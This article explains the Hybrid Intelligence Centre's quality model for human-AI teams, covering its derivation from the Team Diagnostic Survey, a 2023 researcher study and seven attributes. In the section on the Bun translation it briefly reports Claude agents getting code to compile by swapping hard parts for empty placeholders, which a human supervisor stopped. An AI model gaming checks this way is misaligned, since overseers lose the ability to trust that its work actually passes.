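# The Hybrid Intelligence Centre's quality model for human-AI teams

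## Hybrid intelligence, quality models and the Team Diagnostic Survey

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre's quality model is a structured list of properties that affect how good a team of humans and AI systems is. It has seven high-level attributes, including interdependence and purposefulness, and 16 more specific ones beneath them. A group led by Davide Dell'Anna of Utrecht University and Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft University of Technology developed the model from a 2005 questionnaire for human teams. In 2023 the group asked researchers in the field how much of that questionnaire still makes sense when some team members are machines. *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version in May 2024 at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence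 teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026), a longer journal article published in February 2026, set out the model again and reported a test of it.

### Hybrid intelligence

The idea of joining human and machine thinking goes back to the 1950s, and the term "hybrid intelligence" to the late 1970s, when it appeared in work on cybernetics and ergonomics. Some researchers now use the term for decision-making with a human in the loop, others for a kind of collective intelligence or an approach to design. The Dutch group uses the definition in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which describes hybrid intelligence (HI) as the combination of human and machine intelligence to extend human abilities instead of replacing them, and to reach goals that neither humans nor machines could reach alone. Davide Grossi and Catholijn Jonker, who co-wrote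 the agenda, later worked on the quality model.

One of the agenda's examples is a child with learning difficulties who gets help from a remedial teacher, an educational therapist and a small humanoid robot called Nao. The three design a learning programme together. The robot combines the professionals' expertise with its own observations of the child and suggests adjustments, and its company helps the child concentrate for longer.

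The argument for such arrangements is that people and machines have different weaknesses. People handle probabilities badly, favour short-term rewards and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Akata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AI systems beat humans at many pattern recognition and optimization tasks but lacked common sense and general knowledge of the world, and were poor at collaborating and explaining themselves. That description of AI is now considerably out of date. This affects the definition, whose last clause depends on what people and machines can each do alone. The more goals machines can reach by themselves, the fewer human-AI systems qualify.

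The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a ten-year Dutch research programme of six universities: the two in Amsterdam and those of Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. It pursues AI that is collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable, aims that its 2020 agenda presents as research challenges. Collaborative AI works in synergy with people, which requires, among other things, some model of what its human partners believe and want. Adaptive AI learns from people and its surroundings while in use, since tasks, preferences and the team can change after deployment. Responsible AI respects ethical and legal limits. Explainable AI lets humans and machines share their awareness, goals and strategies and explain them to each other. These aims can conflict. A system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe. It is also harder to explain, because someone must be able to trace which data and settings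 were behind a decision at the time it was made.

### Quality models

These broad aims give a designer little help in judging whether a particular system is good. Software engineers use quality models for that purpose. A quality model is a structured description of the characteristics that make a product good, meaning that it satisfies the stated and implied needs of its stakeholders. A prominent example is ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for the quality of systems and software.

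In such a model, software reliability is a quality attribute, meaning a property that affects how good the system is. Reliability cannot be measured directly, so an engineer scores something related to it, such as the average number of hours a program runs between failures. That number is a quality measure. An attribute may have several measures. An attribute with none is still useful as an item on a checklist, but it cannot support a claim that one system is better than another. Dell'Anna and colleagues arrange their attributes much as the standard does, with a few general ones that each branch into more specific ones. They foresee the model being used to find out what an existing team lacks and to design a new team with the attributes in mind from the start.

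Dell'Anna and colleagues wrote the model because they could find no quality model for HI systems and because, in their judgement, the nearest substitutes describe the AI component and neglect the team around it. A 2019 taxonomy by Dellermann and colleagues classifies HI systems by task, learning method, human-to-AI interaction and AI-to-human interaction. Its four kinds of task are recognition, prediction, reasoning and action, categories that Dell'Anna and colleagues regard as centred on the AI's task. Zschech and colleagues offer design principles for HI in computer vision, which also centre on the AI's capabilities. In work on quality, Kuwajima and colleagues merged the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI into ISO/IEC 25010 and proposed characteristics such as controllability and explainability, while Habibullah and colleagues identified quality requirements for machine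 learning. An AI component could meet such requirements even if the people working with it were unsure who was responsible for what.

The complaint is fair about the earlier work's emphasis, but that work does not ignore people. Kuwajima and colleagues also include collaboration effectiveness and reducing risks to human autonomy, and two of Dellermann's four dimensions concern interaction. Dell'Anna and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the focus on AI components "often downplays" ideas such as synergy and interdependence; by 2026 they had softened this to "can downplay".

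The large literature on human-AI teams covers more than the machine, but most of it takes one aspect at a time, such as how an agent can repair a person's trust after damaging it, or how shared mental models (a common picture of the task and of one another) improve the performance of humans and robots. Dell'Anna and colleagues draw on this work throughout, but they found that it lacked a set of desirable properties for the team as a whole that someone could use to analyse a real team. Researchers had already developed instruments of that kind for human teams.

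### The Team Diagnostic Survey

In that research, a team is two or more people who depend on each other to reach a common goal and who succeed or fail together. The input-mediator-output (IMO) model, a common way of modelling teams, starts with inputs such as the members and the difficulty of the task. Mediators, including coordination and trust, turn these into outputs such as learning, satisfaction and the team's ability to carry on. This model has inspired many questionnaires. One systematic review counted 39 surveys of team design, teamwork or effectiveness.

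The Team Diagnostic Survey (TDS) is one of these instruments. Wageman, Hackman and Lehman (2005) developed it to diagnose the strengths and weaknesses of work teams and to research team behaviour and performance, drawing on existing theory about the conditions that help a team to be effective. The version Dell'Anna's group uses covers 22 properties. Nineteen of them belong to six conditions of good team design: three "essentials", which give a team a solid foundation, and three "enablers", which help it become excellent faster. The other three properties are "key task processes", which emerge from the conditions and indicate how well the members are working together.

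| Category | Condition | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Essentials | Real team | Bounded, stable, interdependent |
| Essentials | Compelling direction | Clear, challenging, consequential |
| Essentials | Right people | Diversity, skills |
| Enablers | Sound structure | Whole task, autonomy and judgment, knowledge of results, team size, team norms |
| Enablers | Supportive context | Rewards and recognition, information, education and consultation, material resources |
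| Enablers | Coaching | Availability, helpfulness |
| Key task processes | | Effort, strategy, knowledge and skill |

Team members rate the accuracy of a handful of statements for each property. *Team Assessment*, a web page from Penn State's Clinical and Translational Science Institute, reproduces these statements. One for boundedness is "Anyone who knows this team could accurately name all its members." One for stability is "Different people are constantly joining and leaving this team", where agreement lowers the score. One for norms is "Members of this team agree about how members are expected to behave."

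Team members rate most statements from 1 (highly inaccurate) to 5 (highly accurate), and the team's score for a property is the average over its statements and all respondents. Suppose a member gives the three boundedness statements a 4, a 2 and a 5, and the second is reverse-scored. The 2 counts as a 4, so that member's average is 13/3, or about 4.3. The procedure relies on people describing their own team, and a low score on one property shows where to look for problems.

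Seven further measures concern effectiveness, meaning how well the team actually does. In the account that Dell’Anna and colleagues give, three of them relate to task performance:

- whether the team's users are satisfied with the quality, quantity and timeliness of its work
- whether the members make appropriate choices about how to carry the work out
- whether the team brings enough of the right talent to it

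The fourth is the quality of group processes and interactions. The last three concern members' satisfaction with their relations to one another, with their opportunities to learn and grow, and in general. Strategy and skill appear twice, among the key task processes and among the measures of effectiveness. The 2005 items explain this overlap, since Penn State CTSI lists effort, strategy and knowledge under process criteria of team effectiveness.

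That listing also has five conditions instead of the Dutch group's six, because it puts size, diversity and skills under "enabling structure". The Dutch version's separate "right people" condition, and its label "essentials" for the first three conditions, match the framework that 6 Team Conditions, a business built on Wageman and Hackman's research, promotes today. Most of the difference is in grouping, but the Dutch version also omits "ends versus means", a property that records whether outsiders fix the team's purposes, its methods, both or neither. It would have been natural to ask about this for a team in which people set the goals and leave the methods to a machine. The group also reworded some statements to remove mentions of the surrounding organization. For example, "Excellent team performance pays off in this organization" became "Excellent team performance is rewarded."

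### How well validated the survey is

Wageman and colleagues tested the TDS on data from 2,474 members of 321 teams in a variety of organizations and judged the answers consistent and accurate enough for the survey's purpose. Eisele (2013), in *Validation of the Team Diagnostic Survey and a field experiment*, later analysed answers to a Swedish translation from 533 employees in 97 teams. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related statements, was satisfactory for most factors. He also ran a randomized experiment with 31 of these teams, some of which received feedback based on their survey results. Self-reported effectiveness rose overall between the first and second measurement, and the teams that received feedback scored significantly higher on several factors. Because the teams rated themselves, the experiment is better evidence that feedback changes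 how members see their team than that it changes the work they produce.

*The predictive validity of the team diagnostic survey* (Eisele, 2015) examined a more important question for anyone borrowing the survey's list of conditions, which is whether those conditions go along with good results. In a sample of 214 employees in 33 teams at three large workplaces, the team-level factors predicted both performance and satisfaction, while the factors for organization and coaching predicted neither. Thirty-three teams are few for a statistical model of this size, the model fitted the data only moderately, and a survey at a single point in time cannot separate causes from effects. Even so, the result gives more support to the parts of the TDS about the team's own make-up than to the parts about its surroundings.

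All of these teams were made up of people. The numbers therefore support the TDS as an instrument for human teams, but they don't show whether the same properties matter, or even have a clear meaning, when some members are AI systems.

### Why the group chose it, and what kind of model came out

Dell'Anna and colleagues started from the TDS for two main reasons. Discussions of HI tend to drift toward technology, and they wanted a strongly human-oriented questionnaire that would get the researchers in their study to talk about teams and people. They also considered the survey a good compromise between simplicity, abstractness and coverage, because it was short enough to discuss in an afternoon, general enough to apply to very different teams, and broad enough to cover most of what matters about human teams. In addition, practitioners already used it, and the group wanted a practical tool.

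These are sensible reasons to start from the TDS, but they do not show that it is the best starting point. The group did not compare it with the other surveys, and lists using alternative team models as further work. The choice also affected the resulting quality model, because a property missing from the TDS could be included only if it came from a participant or the wider literature. The group lists team cohesion and privacy, for example, among the topics for later study.

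Dell'Anna and colleagues offer the quality model as a guide for designing and evaluating HI teams, not as a new theory of how teams behave. The IMO model and related models are meant to explain why a team functions as it does, and the group leaves a comparable theory of HI teams to future research. A designer can use the quality model to decide what to check in a team, but it does not explain how one attribute brings about another, or how much a team's performance would improve with more of a given attribute.

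## Which properties of human teams carry over to teams with AI

In May 2023, Dell’Anna and colleagues brought together 50 researchers from projects related to hybrid intelligence to discuss how well the TDS fits teams with AI members. A team survey needs a team to describe, so the group prepared four examples and showed a short video about each:

- **Warehouse:** people and robots restock shelves, process orders and count inventory.
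- **Entertainment:** a recommender such as Netflix suggests films and shows to one person, who responds by choosing or rejecting them.
- **Research:** a researcher and an AI assistant such as Elicit review literature or write a research proposal.
- **Shepherd:** a shepherd and one or more dogs guard and move sheep.

The last team has no AI in it. The group included it because some designers use cooperation between species as a metaphor for cooperation between people and machines.

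### The questionnaires and the people who answered them

The group split 61 statements from the TDS into three questionnaires so that nobody had to work through all 22 properties. The first covered the eight essentials, such as boundedness and a clear direction, and the second nine enablers, such as team norms and rewards. The third covered the three key task processes and the two coaching properties, which the group moved there to even out the workload.

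After a half-hour introduction, the participants formed 15 groups of three or four. Each group received one questionnaire at random and spent about two and a half hours discussing its statements, without having to agree. Participants then filled in an online survey individually during May and June. For each property, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the statements fitted each team and explained their ratings and any difficulties in their own words. They also answered yes or no when asked whether the statements were important for HI systems.

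Only 15 of the 50 completed the survey, five for each questionnaire. In the results for individual properties, "100%" therefore means five people, "80%" four and "60%" three. Even if the respondents were a random sample of researchers, five yeses out of five would give a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 100%, and three out of five from about 15% to 95%, so five answers are too few to distinguish these two levels of support reliably. The respondents were also volunteers who had just discussed the questions with colleagues, although Dell'Anna et al. report that the five answers to each questionnaire came from at least two discussion groups.

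### How the 22 properties fared

The group treated a property as directly applicable to HI teams if all five respondents called it important and none found it difficult to understand or apply to the examples. Nine other properties each had support from at least four respondents but failed part of this test. The remaining five each had support from only three, and respondents found all of them hard to apply.

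| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| Important to all five and well understood | Bounded, interdependent, clear, consequential, diversity, autonomy and judgment, team size, team norms |
| Important to at least four, but not directly applicable | Stable, challenging, skills, knowledge of results, information, education and consultation, material resources, strategy, knowledge and skill |
| Mixed support | Whole task, rewards and recognition, coaching availability, coaching helpfulness, effort |

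A majority of respondents supported each property. This is weak evidence of importance, because a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish what a team needs from what would be nice to have. Respondents also unanimously supported some properties that they had trouble applying, such as strategy and information.

A single answer could move a property from one row to another. For example, no respondent reported difficulty understanding stability, but one did not consider it important, so stability is not in the top row.

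Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that properties concerning a team's structure, composition and goals make sense for HI teams. Social and personal aspects, except norms, are harder to apply, as are team processes such as developing a strategy. This pattern is plausible. Five of the eight directly applicable properties came from the questionnaire on essentials, three from the one on enablers and none from the one on processes and coaching. But different people answered different questionnaires, which may explain some of that difference.

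The survey also asked everyone to rate how important the TDS's seven measures of effectiveness are for HI systems, on a five-point scale. "Very important" was the most common rating for every measure, and at least 12 of the 14 people who answered rated each one moderately important or higher. All 14 gave at least that rating to the appropriateness of the team's strategy and the quality of its group processes. Support was a little weaker for members' satisfaction with their relations and for their opportunities to grow, which are harder to interpret when the member is a machine. The group concluded that all seven measures matter for HI teams.

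### Did the example teams have these properties?

The ratings of the four teams were much less favourable than the ratings of importance. These are the mean scores for the eight directly applicable properties:

| Property | Warehouse | Entertainment | Research | Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Interdependent | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Clear | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
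| Consequential | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Diversity | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Autonomy and judgment | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Team size | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Team norms | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Among the human-AI teams, only the warehouse's clarity of direction and the research team's size scored above 4. The shepherd and dogs had the highest mean, without a tie, on 15 of the 22 properties. Respondents attributed the lack of clear direction to the AI's poor grasp of context. For example, a recommender may not account for how the weather affects what someone wants to watch. Respondents also found it unclear what information the AI used and what it was optimizing for.

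These scores are outsiders' impressions of teams in a video, whereas the TDS relies on members who know their own team. The group does not present them as a definitive assessment, and the averages do not show how much the raters disagreed. The warehouse's average of 2.8 for interdependence has a standard deviation of 1.6, which is possible only if the five ratings were 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5.

Interdependence is the most awkward result, because all five respondents considered it important but all three human-AI teams scored below the middle of the scale on it. One participant explained that the people in these teams could manage without the AI, which "cannot do any work on its own". A shepherd, by contrast, can hardly manage a large flock without dogs.

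The choice of examples probably contributed to the low scores. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the teams in 53 experimental papers by features such as leadership, communication and how much members depend on each other's work. In the largest cluster, which has 18 studies, one AI assists one person, usually by recommending an answer that the person can accept or reject. Either could technically do the task alone, though in theory they do better together. The recommender and the research assistant in the Dutch study resemble this arrangement.

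Members of other human-AI teams depend on each other much more. In 11 of the studies that Hughes and Habli reviewed, three or more members with different roles worked closely together, such as an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on simulated reconnaissance flights. In another six, one person and one AI had to cooperate, typically because neither could perform every action or because one had information that the other lacked. The low scores in the Dutch study therefore apply more to AI assistants than to human-AI teams in general.

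### Human-AI asymmetry

Many of the difficulties that respondents reported come from human-AI asymmetry, meaning differences that make a property apply only to human members or only to AI members. For example, the TDS covers whether members show commitment by putting in extra time and effort. A person who stays late gives something up for the team, but it is unclear what a program gives up by running for longer. One respondent objected that non-humans "lack intrinsic motivation toward team success".

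In other statements, respondents did not know what it would mean for an AI to stretch itself to reach a goal, fall into mindless routines, share special knowledge or receive a reward. Another concern about rewards was that a system that imposes its own division of tasks might leave people's autonomy and creativity unrewarded. Some respondents could think of nothing like coaching in existing systems except FAQs, help desks and tutorials, which leave people to work out for themselves how to use the AI better. The group is therefore unsure whether coaching and rewards are relevant to HI teams.

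Even if the statements are reworded, someone must decide whose behaviour counts. If the people in a team learn from experience and the AI does not, it is unclear whether the team as a whole does. Averaging over all members would hide the difference, and scoring only the people would leave out the AI. The answer can also depend on the setting. Respondents thought that replacing one warehouse robot with another would barely affect the team, while several people sharing one Netflix account could change who belongs to the team.

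The problem also arises outside the TDS. Hughes and Habli used a classification that psychologists had made for human teams, and they had to reinterpret two of its six features. It was hard to say where an AI running on a computer is located relative to its teammates, or how long a team in an experiment exists. They left both features out when they grouped the studies.

#### Does an update create a new team member?

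Respondents also asked whether a change to an AI's algorithm counts as a change in membership, "given that the interactions may change dramatically". Dell’Anna and colleagues connect this question to research on whether updates fit what users have learned about a system.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Paid workers judged 150 objects one after another, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned them 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost them 16, and working out the answer themselves earned nothing. Accepting all the advice also earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. Workers could therefore make money only by learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong.

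Halfway through, the researchers updated the AI for some workers to a version that was right 85% of the time. If the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had handled correctly, the teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate AI, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. If the update introduced no new errors, the teams did better. Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they used more data to retrain a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40.

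People can also experience an update as the loss of someone they worked with. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o, but restored it as an option within days, after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from that protest. About 13% described practical dependence on the model, for example at work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One creative professional had treated it as a business partner, and other users wrote as if the company had taken away a trusted colleague. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all used a hashtag for keeping the old model, so they cannot show how common such feelings were.

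Wageman and colleagues valued stable membership because it gives people time to learn how to work together. By that reasoning, an update to the AI affects a team's stability when people can no longer rely on what they have learned about it. Replacing a warehouse robot with an identical one would not affect stability.

### Judgements about the AI of 2023

Some of the respondents' objections depended on what AI could do at the time. The remark that AI cannot do any work on its own is no longer true. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to about 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude worked in parallel, and after 11 days the new version passed Bun's entire test suite. The job cost around $165,000 at list prices and introduced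 19 known errors, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but companies were already using the new version in their own products when the account appeared.

Sumner supervised the agents throughout, first spending about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to the translation and then monitoring the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, some instances ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. In the TDS's vocabulary this rule was a team norm, one of the properties that respondents had found easy to apply to AI. Later, Claude got code to compile by replacing the difficult parts with empty placeholders, and a changed instruction stopped this within hours. The participant who said that AI cannot work on its own also said that an AI either can or cannot do something. That claim does not fit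 this case well either, because what the agents achieved depended partly on how a person directed them.

The people and the agents in this case also depended on each other. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, and says the team would never have taken it on that way. The agents needed someone to choose the goal and correct the process. A team like this would probably score higher on interdependence than a researcher using the 2023 version of Elicit, even though its agents can do far more alone than Elicit could.

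The questions about effort and reward remain open even when a model is more capable. The TDS statement is about commitment to the team, which can't be measured by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. The translation used 690 million output tokens, which could be called a great deal of effort, but that number only measures what the project consumed.

In their 2026 article, Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend repeating the study as AI advances. They expect the focus to shift from whether an AI can do a task to mutual learning and joint decisions about how to do it and who should do it. Rewards and recognition for AI members might then become more relevant, as might how easily an AI member can be replaced and whether teammates can tell AI members apart. To help anyone who wants to repeat the study, they have published the handouts, the survey and a spreadsheet of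 all the responses.

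## The seven attributes, and what they say about collaboration, responsibility and explainability

To turn the survey results into a quality model, Dell'Anna and colleagues merged some TDS properties, rewrote others and left out 12 of the 22. The first six attributes draw on the remaining ten, which are the eight that respondents had found important and easy to apply, plus stability and skills. The seventh attribute, effectiveness, comes from the TDS's separate measures of how well a team performs.

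| Attribute | TDS source | Refined attribute | The degree to which... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Bounded, stable | Team structure transparency | members share knowledge of the team's composition, roles and hierarchy |
| | | Members identifiability | members can identify each other |
| Interdependence | Interdependent | Mutual dependency | members depend on each other for their goals and tasks |
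| | | Communication mechanisms | members rely on ways of communicating to achieve them |
| | | Coordination mechanisms | members rely on ways of coordinating to achieve them |
| Competency | Team size, diversity, skills | Skills comprehensiveness | the members' combined skills cover what the goals and tasks need |
| | | Strengths and weaknesses transparency | members share knowledge of what each of them knows and is good or bad at |
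| Purposefulness | Clear, consequential | Objectives consequentiality | the team's purpose matters to its human members and stakeholders |
| | | Objectives transparency | members share knowledge of the objectives and how tasks serve them |
| Initiative | Autonomy and judgment | Autonomy | the team's structure lets members operate independently |
| | | Proactivity | the team's structure lets members act on their own motivation toward its objectives |
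| Normativity | Team norms | Norm transparency | members share knowledge of the team's norms |
| | | Norm awareness | members reason about the norms and adjust their behaviour to them |
| Effectiveness | Seven measures of effectiveness | Task performance | the team's users are satisfied with its work |
| | | Quality of group processes | the team becomes more effective over time |
| | | Members satisfaction | the team contributes to its members' learning, growth and satisfaction |

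Four of the refined attributes have "transparency" in their names. Here the word means that the members, including the AI members, share knowledge about some aspect of the team. In writing about AI, it usually means that people can see how a system works. A program whose code people can fully inspect contributes little to the team's transparency if it has no information about who does what.

### How the survey properties changed

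The TDS statements on boundedness cover only whether people know who is on the team. Some respondents also wanted clear roles, so the group added roles and hierarchy. It included identifiability because members need to recognize each other to adjust their expectations and personalize their interactions.

Dell'Anna and colleagues did not make stable membership a separate attribute because some AI members, such as warehouse robots, are replaceable. They say they included some aspects of stability in boundedness, but neither definition mentions change over time. A team that replaces its AI every week could do well on both attributes as long as everyone hears about each replacement. The reason for valuing stability fits better under strengths and weaknesses transparency, because a replacement or an update can make people's knowledge of an AI outdated.

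Interdependence stays closest to the survey. One of the TDS statements that Penn State CTSI reproduces mentions "a great deal of communication and coordination among members", and the group made each an attribute. Both definitions concern how much members rely on these mechanisms, not how well the mechanisms work. For example, people who must constantly radio a robot to keep it out of their way rely heavily on communication, but a better floor plan might improve the team by making most of those messages unnecessary. Dell'Anna and colleagues also cite coactive design, a method for human-robot systems that more specifically requires partners to be able to observe, predict and direct each other.

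The largest loss is in competency, which replaces team size, diversity and skills. The group kept skills even though respondents had found them hard to apply, and followed a suggestion to mention the "strengths and weaknesses of each human or AI". Psychologists call knowing what one's teammates know transactive memory, and it helps a team combine its members' knowledge. But neither refined attribute mentions size or diversity, although both were among the eight properties that respondents had found important and easy to apply. A team of one person and twenty copies of one AI model might have every skill the job needs, but it could still be too large to supervise, and all twenty copies might overlook the same thing. The TDS would draw attention to both problems with its statements about whether a team is larger than necessary and whether it has a broad enough range of perspectives.

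Purposefulness combines the clear and consequential properties and omits "challenging", which respondents could not easily apply to a machine. The TDS statements on consequence concern the people a team serves. The group added the team's human members, but not its AI members, to keep people at the centre. Objectives transparency requires that the goal is clear and that members know how their tasks contribute to it. Respondents had mentioned a "knowledge asymmetry between AI and humans" in recognizing when the team is doing well.

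Normativity includes clear standards of behaviour, as in the TDS, and adds norm awareness because some respondents wanted AI members that take norms into account. Taken literally, norm awareness excludes a robot that stops at a painted line only because its engineers programmed it to, since the robot does not reason about the rule. A team may need only reliable obedience from many simple machines.

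The group defines quality of group processes only in terms of improvement over time, which is narrower than the name suggests. A team that works superbly and stays at that level would have little of this attribute. In the TDS, the quality of a team's interactions also includes whether members are unpleasant to each other and whether working together energizes them.

The other 12 TDS properties, including coaching, rewards and effort, have no attribute of their own. In 2024 the group suggested that a later version could connect two of them, information and material resources, with information systems and training data. This would bring the model closer to existing quality models for AI.

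### Why initiative belongs to the team's structure

The TDS statements behind initiative concern whether a team's work leaves room for judgement. Dell'Anna and colleagues define autonomy and proactivity as properties of the team's structure because people often want to keep control over the AI members of a team. If autonomy were a trait of the AI, installing a more independent system would always count as improving the team's autonomy, even if no one could control the system any longer.

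A robot that can plan its own routes might be allowed to use any free aisle in one warehouse but need a supervisor's approval to leave its usual path in another. Its abilities are the same in both, but the first warehouse's rules give it more autonomy. If people can change the level of autonomy as circumstances require, researchers call the arrangement adjustable autonomy.

The structure also determines how much autonomy the people have. Suppose the software that lets the robots choose their routes also assigns each worker an item to pick and a number of seconds to pick it in. The robots then have considerable freedom and the workers almost none, so a designer would need to consider robot autonomy and worker autonomy separately.

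The definition doesn't specify how much autonomy is right. *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (Metzger, 2026), a research proposal about software teams, lists a more specific criterion from human-computer interaction research, that it should be clear when an agent may act alone and when it must consult a person. Metzger expects that people could check such criteria by examining the agent's specifications, prompts and constraints before a team starts work.

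### The warehouse team

A designer has to describe a team before judging it. Hughes and Habli suggest that researchers start with how many people and AI systems are in the team, what roles each kind has and how they interact. The quality attributes lead to further questions about whether the arrangement is a good one. Dell’Anna and colleagues do not work through the whole list for the warehouse team from their survey, but their definitions suggest questions such as these:

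- Boundedness: Does everyone know what each robot is there to do and who can overrule whom? Can a robot tell a trained operator from a visitor?
- Interdependence: Which jobs need both a person and a robot? How does a robot signal that it is stuck, and what stops the two from restocking the same shelf?
- Competency: Can the team handle everything in stock, including fragile items and boxes without labels? Do the workers know what the robots tend to drop, and does the software account for what each worker can safely lift?
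- Purposefulness: Who benefits from an accurate count? When an order is late, do the members know whether speed or accuracy comes first?
- Initiative: May a robot recount a shelf when the numbers look wrong? May a worker change the order of tasks without asking?
- Normativity: Do people and robots know who gives way in a narrow aisle? Does a robot change its behaviour when the aisle is crowded?
- Effectiveness: Are the customers satisfied? Does the team make fewer mistakes than it did six months ago? Do the workers learn anything from the job?

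Some of these questions apply to only one kind of member. The group gives the example of members identifiability, which may be relevant for the robots but not for the people, "unless robots have unique characteristics". This seems to mean that a robot may need to recognize individual workers, since they have different skills and permissions, while the workers need to tell the robots apart only if the robots differ, for example if one can lift heavier loads or has a faulty gripper.

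Members satisfaction, by contrast, is easier to apply to people than to machines. A worker can find the job frustrating or learn from it, but it is unclear what either would mean for a robot. The group also thinks recognition and coaching might matter only for the people. It therefore recommends choosing different attributes for different kinds of members and teams. This makes the list fit each team better but makes teams harder to compare, since their designers may have used different lists.

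### Comparison with the Centre's four aims

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre wants AI to be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. Dell'Anna and colleagues do not match the attributes in their quality model to these aims, but comparing the two shows what a designer could overlook by using the model alone.

The seven attributes cover collaboration better than responsibility or explainability. VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence*, a web page about the Centre, includes "awareness of each other's strengths and limitations" in the aim of collaboration, which is close to the definition of strengths and weaknesses transparency. Interdependence, clear roles and shared objectives also support collaboration, and Metzger counts the 2026 article among work on measuring it. The main gap is what Akata and colleagues call theory of mind, a member's picture of what another member currently believes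 and wants. The transparency attributes mostly cover more lasting facts. For example, a robot could know that someone is a trained packer but not realize that the packer hasn't seen the robot approaching.

Adaptivity is almost absent from the model, although Akata and colleagues considered it necessary for an HI system "to function at all". Dell'Anna and colleagues mention it as a possible addition, derived from the TDS strategy property. They suggest it might apply only to people, because current AI has limited flexibility in finding new ways to work. That is no longer a safe assumption. For example, the agents that translated Bun found a new but unwelcome way to make code compile.

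Quality of group processes partly covers adaptivity, because a team usually has to learn something to keep improving. But the people may do all the learning while the AI stays the same, and a team that improves steadily under familiar conditions may still cope badly when conditions change.

The model addresses responsibility through normativity and the significance of the team's objectives. The group connects norms with research on ethical reasoning and on designing AI around human values. But a team could have these attributes and still behave badly. The norms are the team's own, so a sales team could know and follow a norm of hiding fees from customers. An objective can also matter greatly to stakeholders because it harms them. Akata and colleagues take a wider view of responsible AI, which includes legal constraints, people's ability to dispute a decision and liability for what an autonomous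 system does.

None of the seven attributes is specifically about explainability. The Centre's aim involves sharing knowledge as well as explaining it, and the four transparency attributes cover much of the sharing. Explanations can produce shared knowledge, but people can also learn an AI's role and weaknesses from a manual or from experience. Even complete knowledge of a team's roles, skills, goals and norms does not include the reasons for a particular decision.

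### A diagnosis without reasons

A medical case shows why those reasons can matter. The materials for HI Comp (2024), a competition in which participants applied the quality model, describe Susan, a middle-aged patient with a range of symptoms that none of her many doctors could make sense of. She turns to a team of medical professionals and AI systems.

Suppose everyone in this team knows that the AI is good at recognizing rare diseases but unreliable for patients who take several drugs. They also know that the team aims to be accurate and quick, that a doctor makes the final diagnosis, and that treatment must wait for the doctor's approval. The AI then proposes a rare immune disease but cannot explain why.

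The team has all four kinds of transparency, but the doctor still doesn't know why the AI chose the immune disease over a drug side effect with similar symptoms. Akata and colleagues note that people usually want this kind of explanation, of why one thing happened instead of another. Knowing the AI's general strengths and weaknesses helps the doctor decide how far to trust it with patients like Susan, but doesn't show whether it took her medication into account. The team can manage without an explanation if there is a reliable blood test for the disease, but not having one is a serious problem if the only way to find out is to start a risky treatment.

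The existing attributes cover this case indirectly at best. Participants in the competitions associated communication mechanisms with members explaining their decisions, but the definition of that attribute does not mention explanations. A team could also adopt a norm that every diagnosis must come with reasons, but a designer would adopt it only after thinking of explanations independently, and a checklist is most useful for things its users might otherwise forget.

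The norm would also have to specify what counts as a good explanation. Akata and colleagues observe that many earlier studies examined how explanations help users, but not whether the explanations were faithful to the algorithm's actual decision. A convincing but false explanation could mislead Susan's doctor more than no explanation would.

### A mistake that nobody answers for

Suppose a warehouse robot puts a heavy box on an upper shelf, and the shelf collapses and injures a worker. The robot kept to the weight limit in its database. Another worker confirmed the load on a screen, as the rules require, and the supervisor had approved the layout. The limit was wrong because the robot's supplier had copied it from a different type of shelf. Everyone in the team knew and followed the norms, but nobody has the job of finding out what went wrong, compensating the injured worker or correcting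 the limit.

Team structure transparency comes closest to covering this problem. One competition entry linked unclear roles to "confusion over task ownership and responsibilities", and Dell'Anna and colleagues cite research on accountability in support of clear roles. The worker at the screen was responsible for confirming the load and did so, but being responsible for a task is different from having to answer for its consequences.

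The omission is surprising because Dell'Anna and colleagues write that teamwork requires "mutual accountability" from all members. One likely reason is that accountability is not among the 22 TDS properties that respondents discussed. Accountability is also difficult to apply to a machine. A robot has no money of its own to pay compensation, and Akata and colleagues leave open whether machines should be accountable at all.

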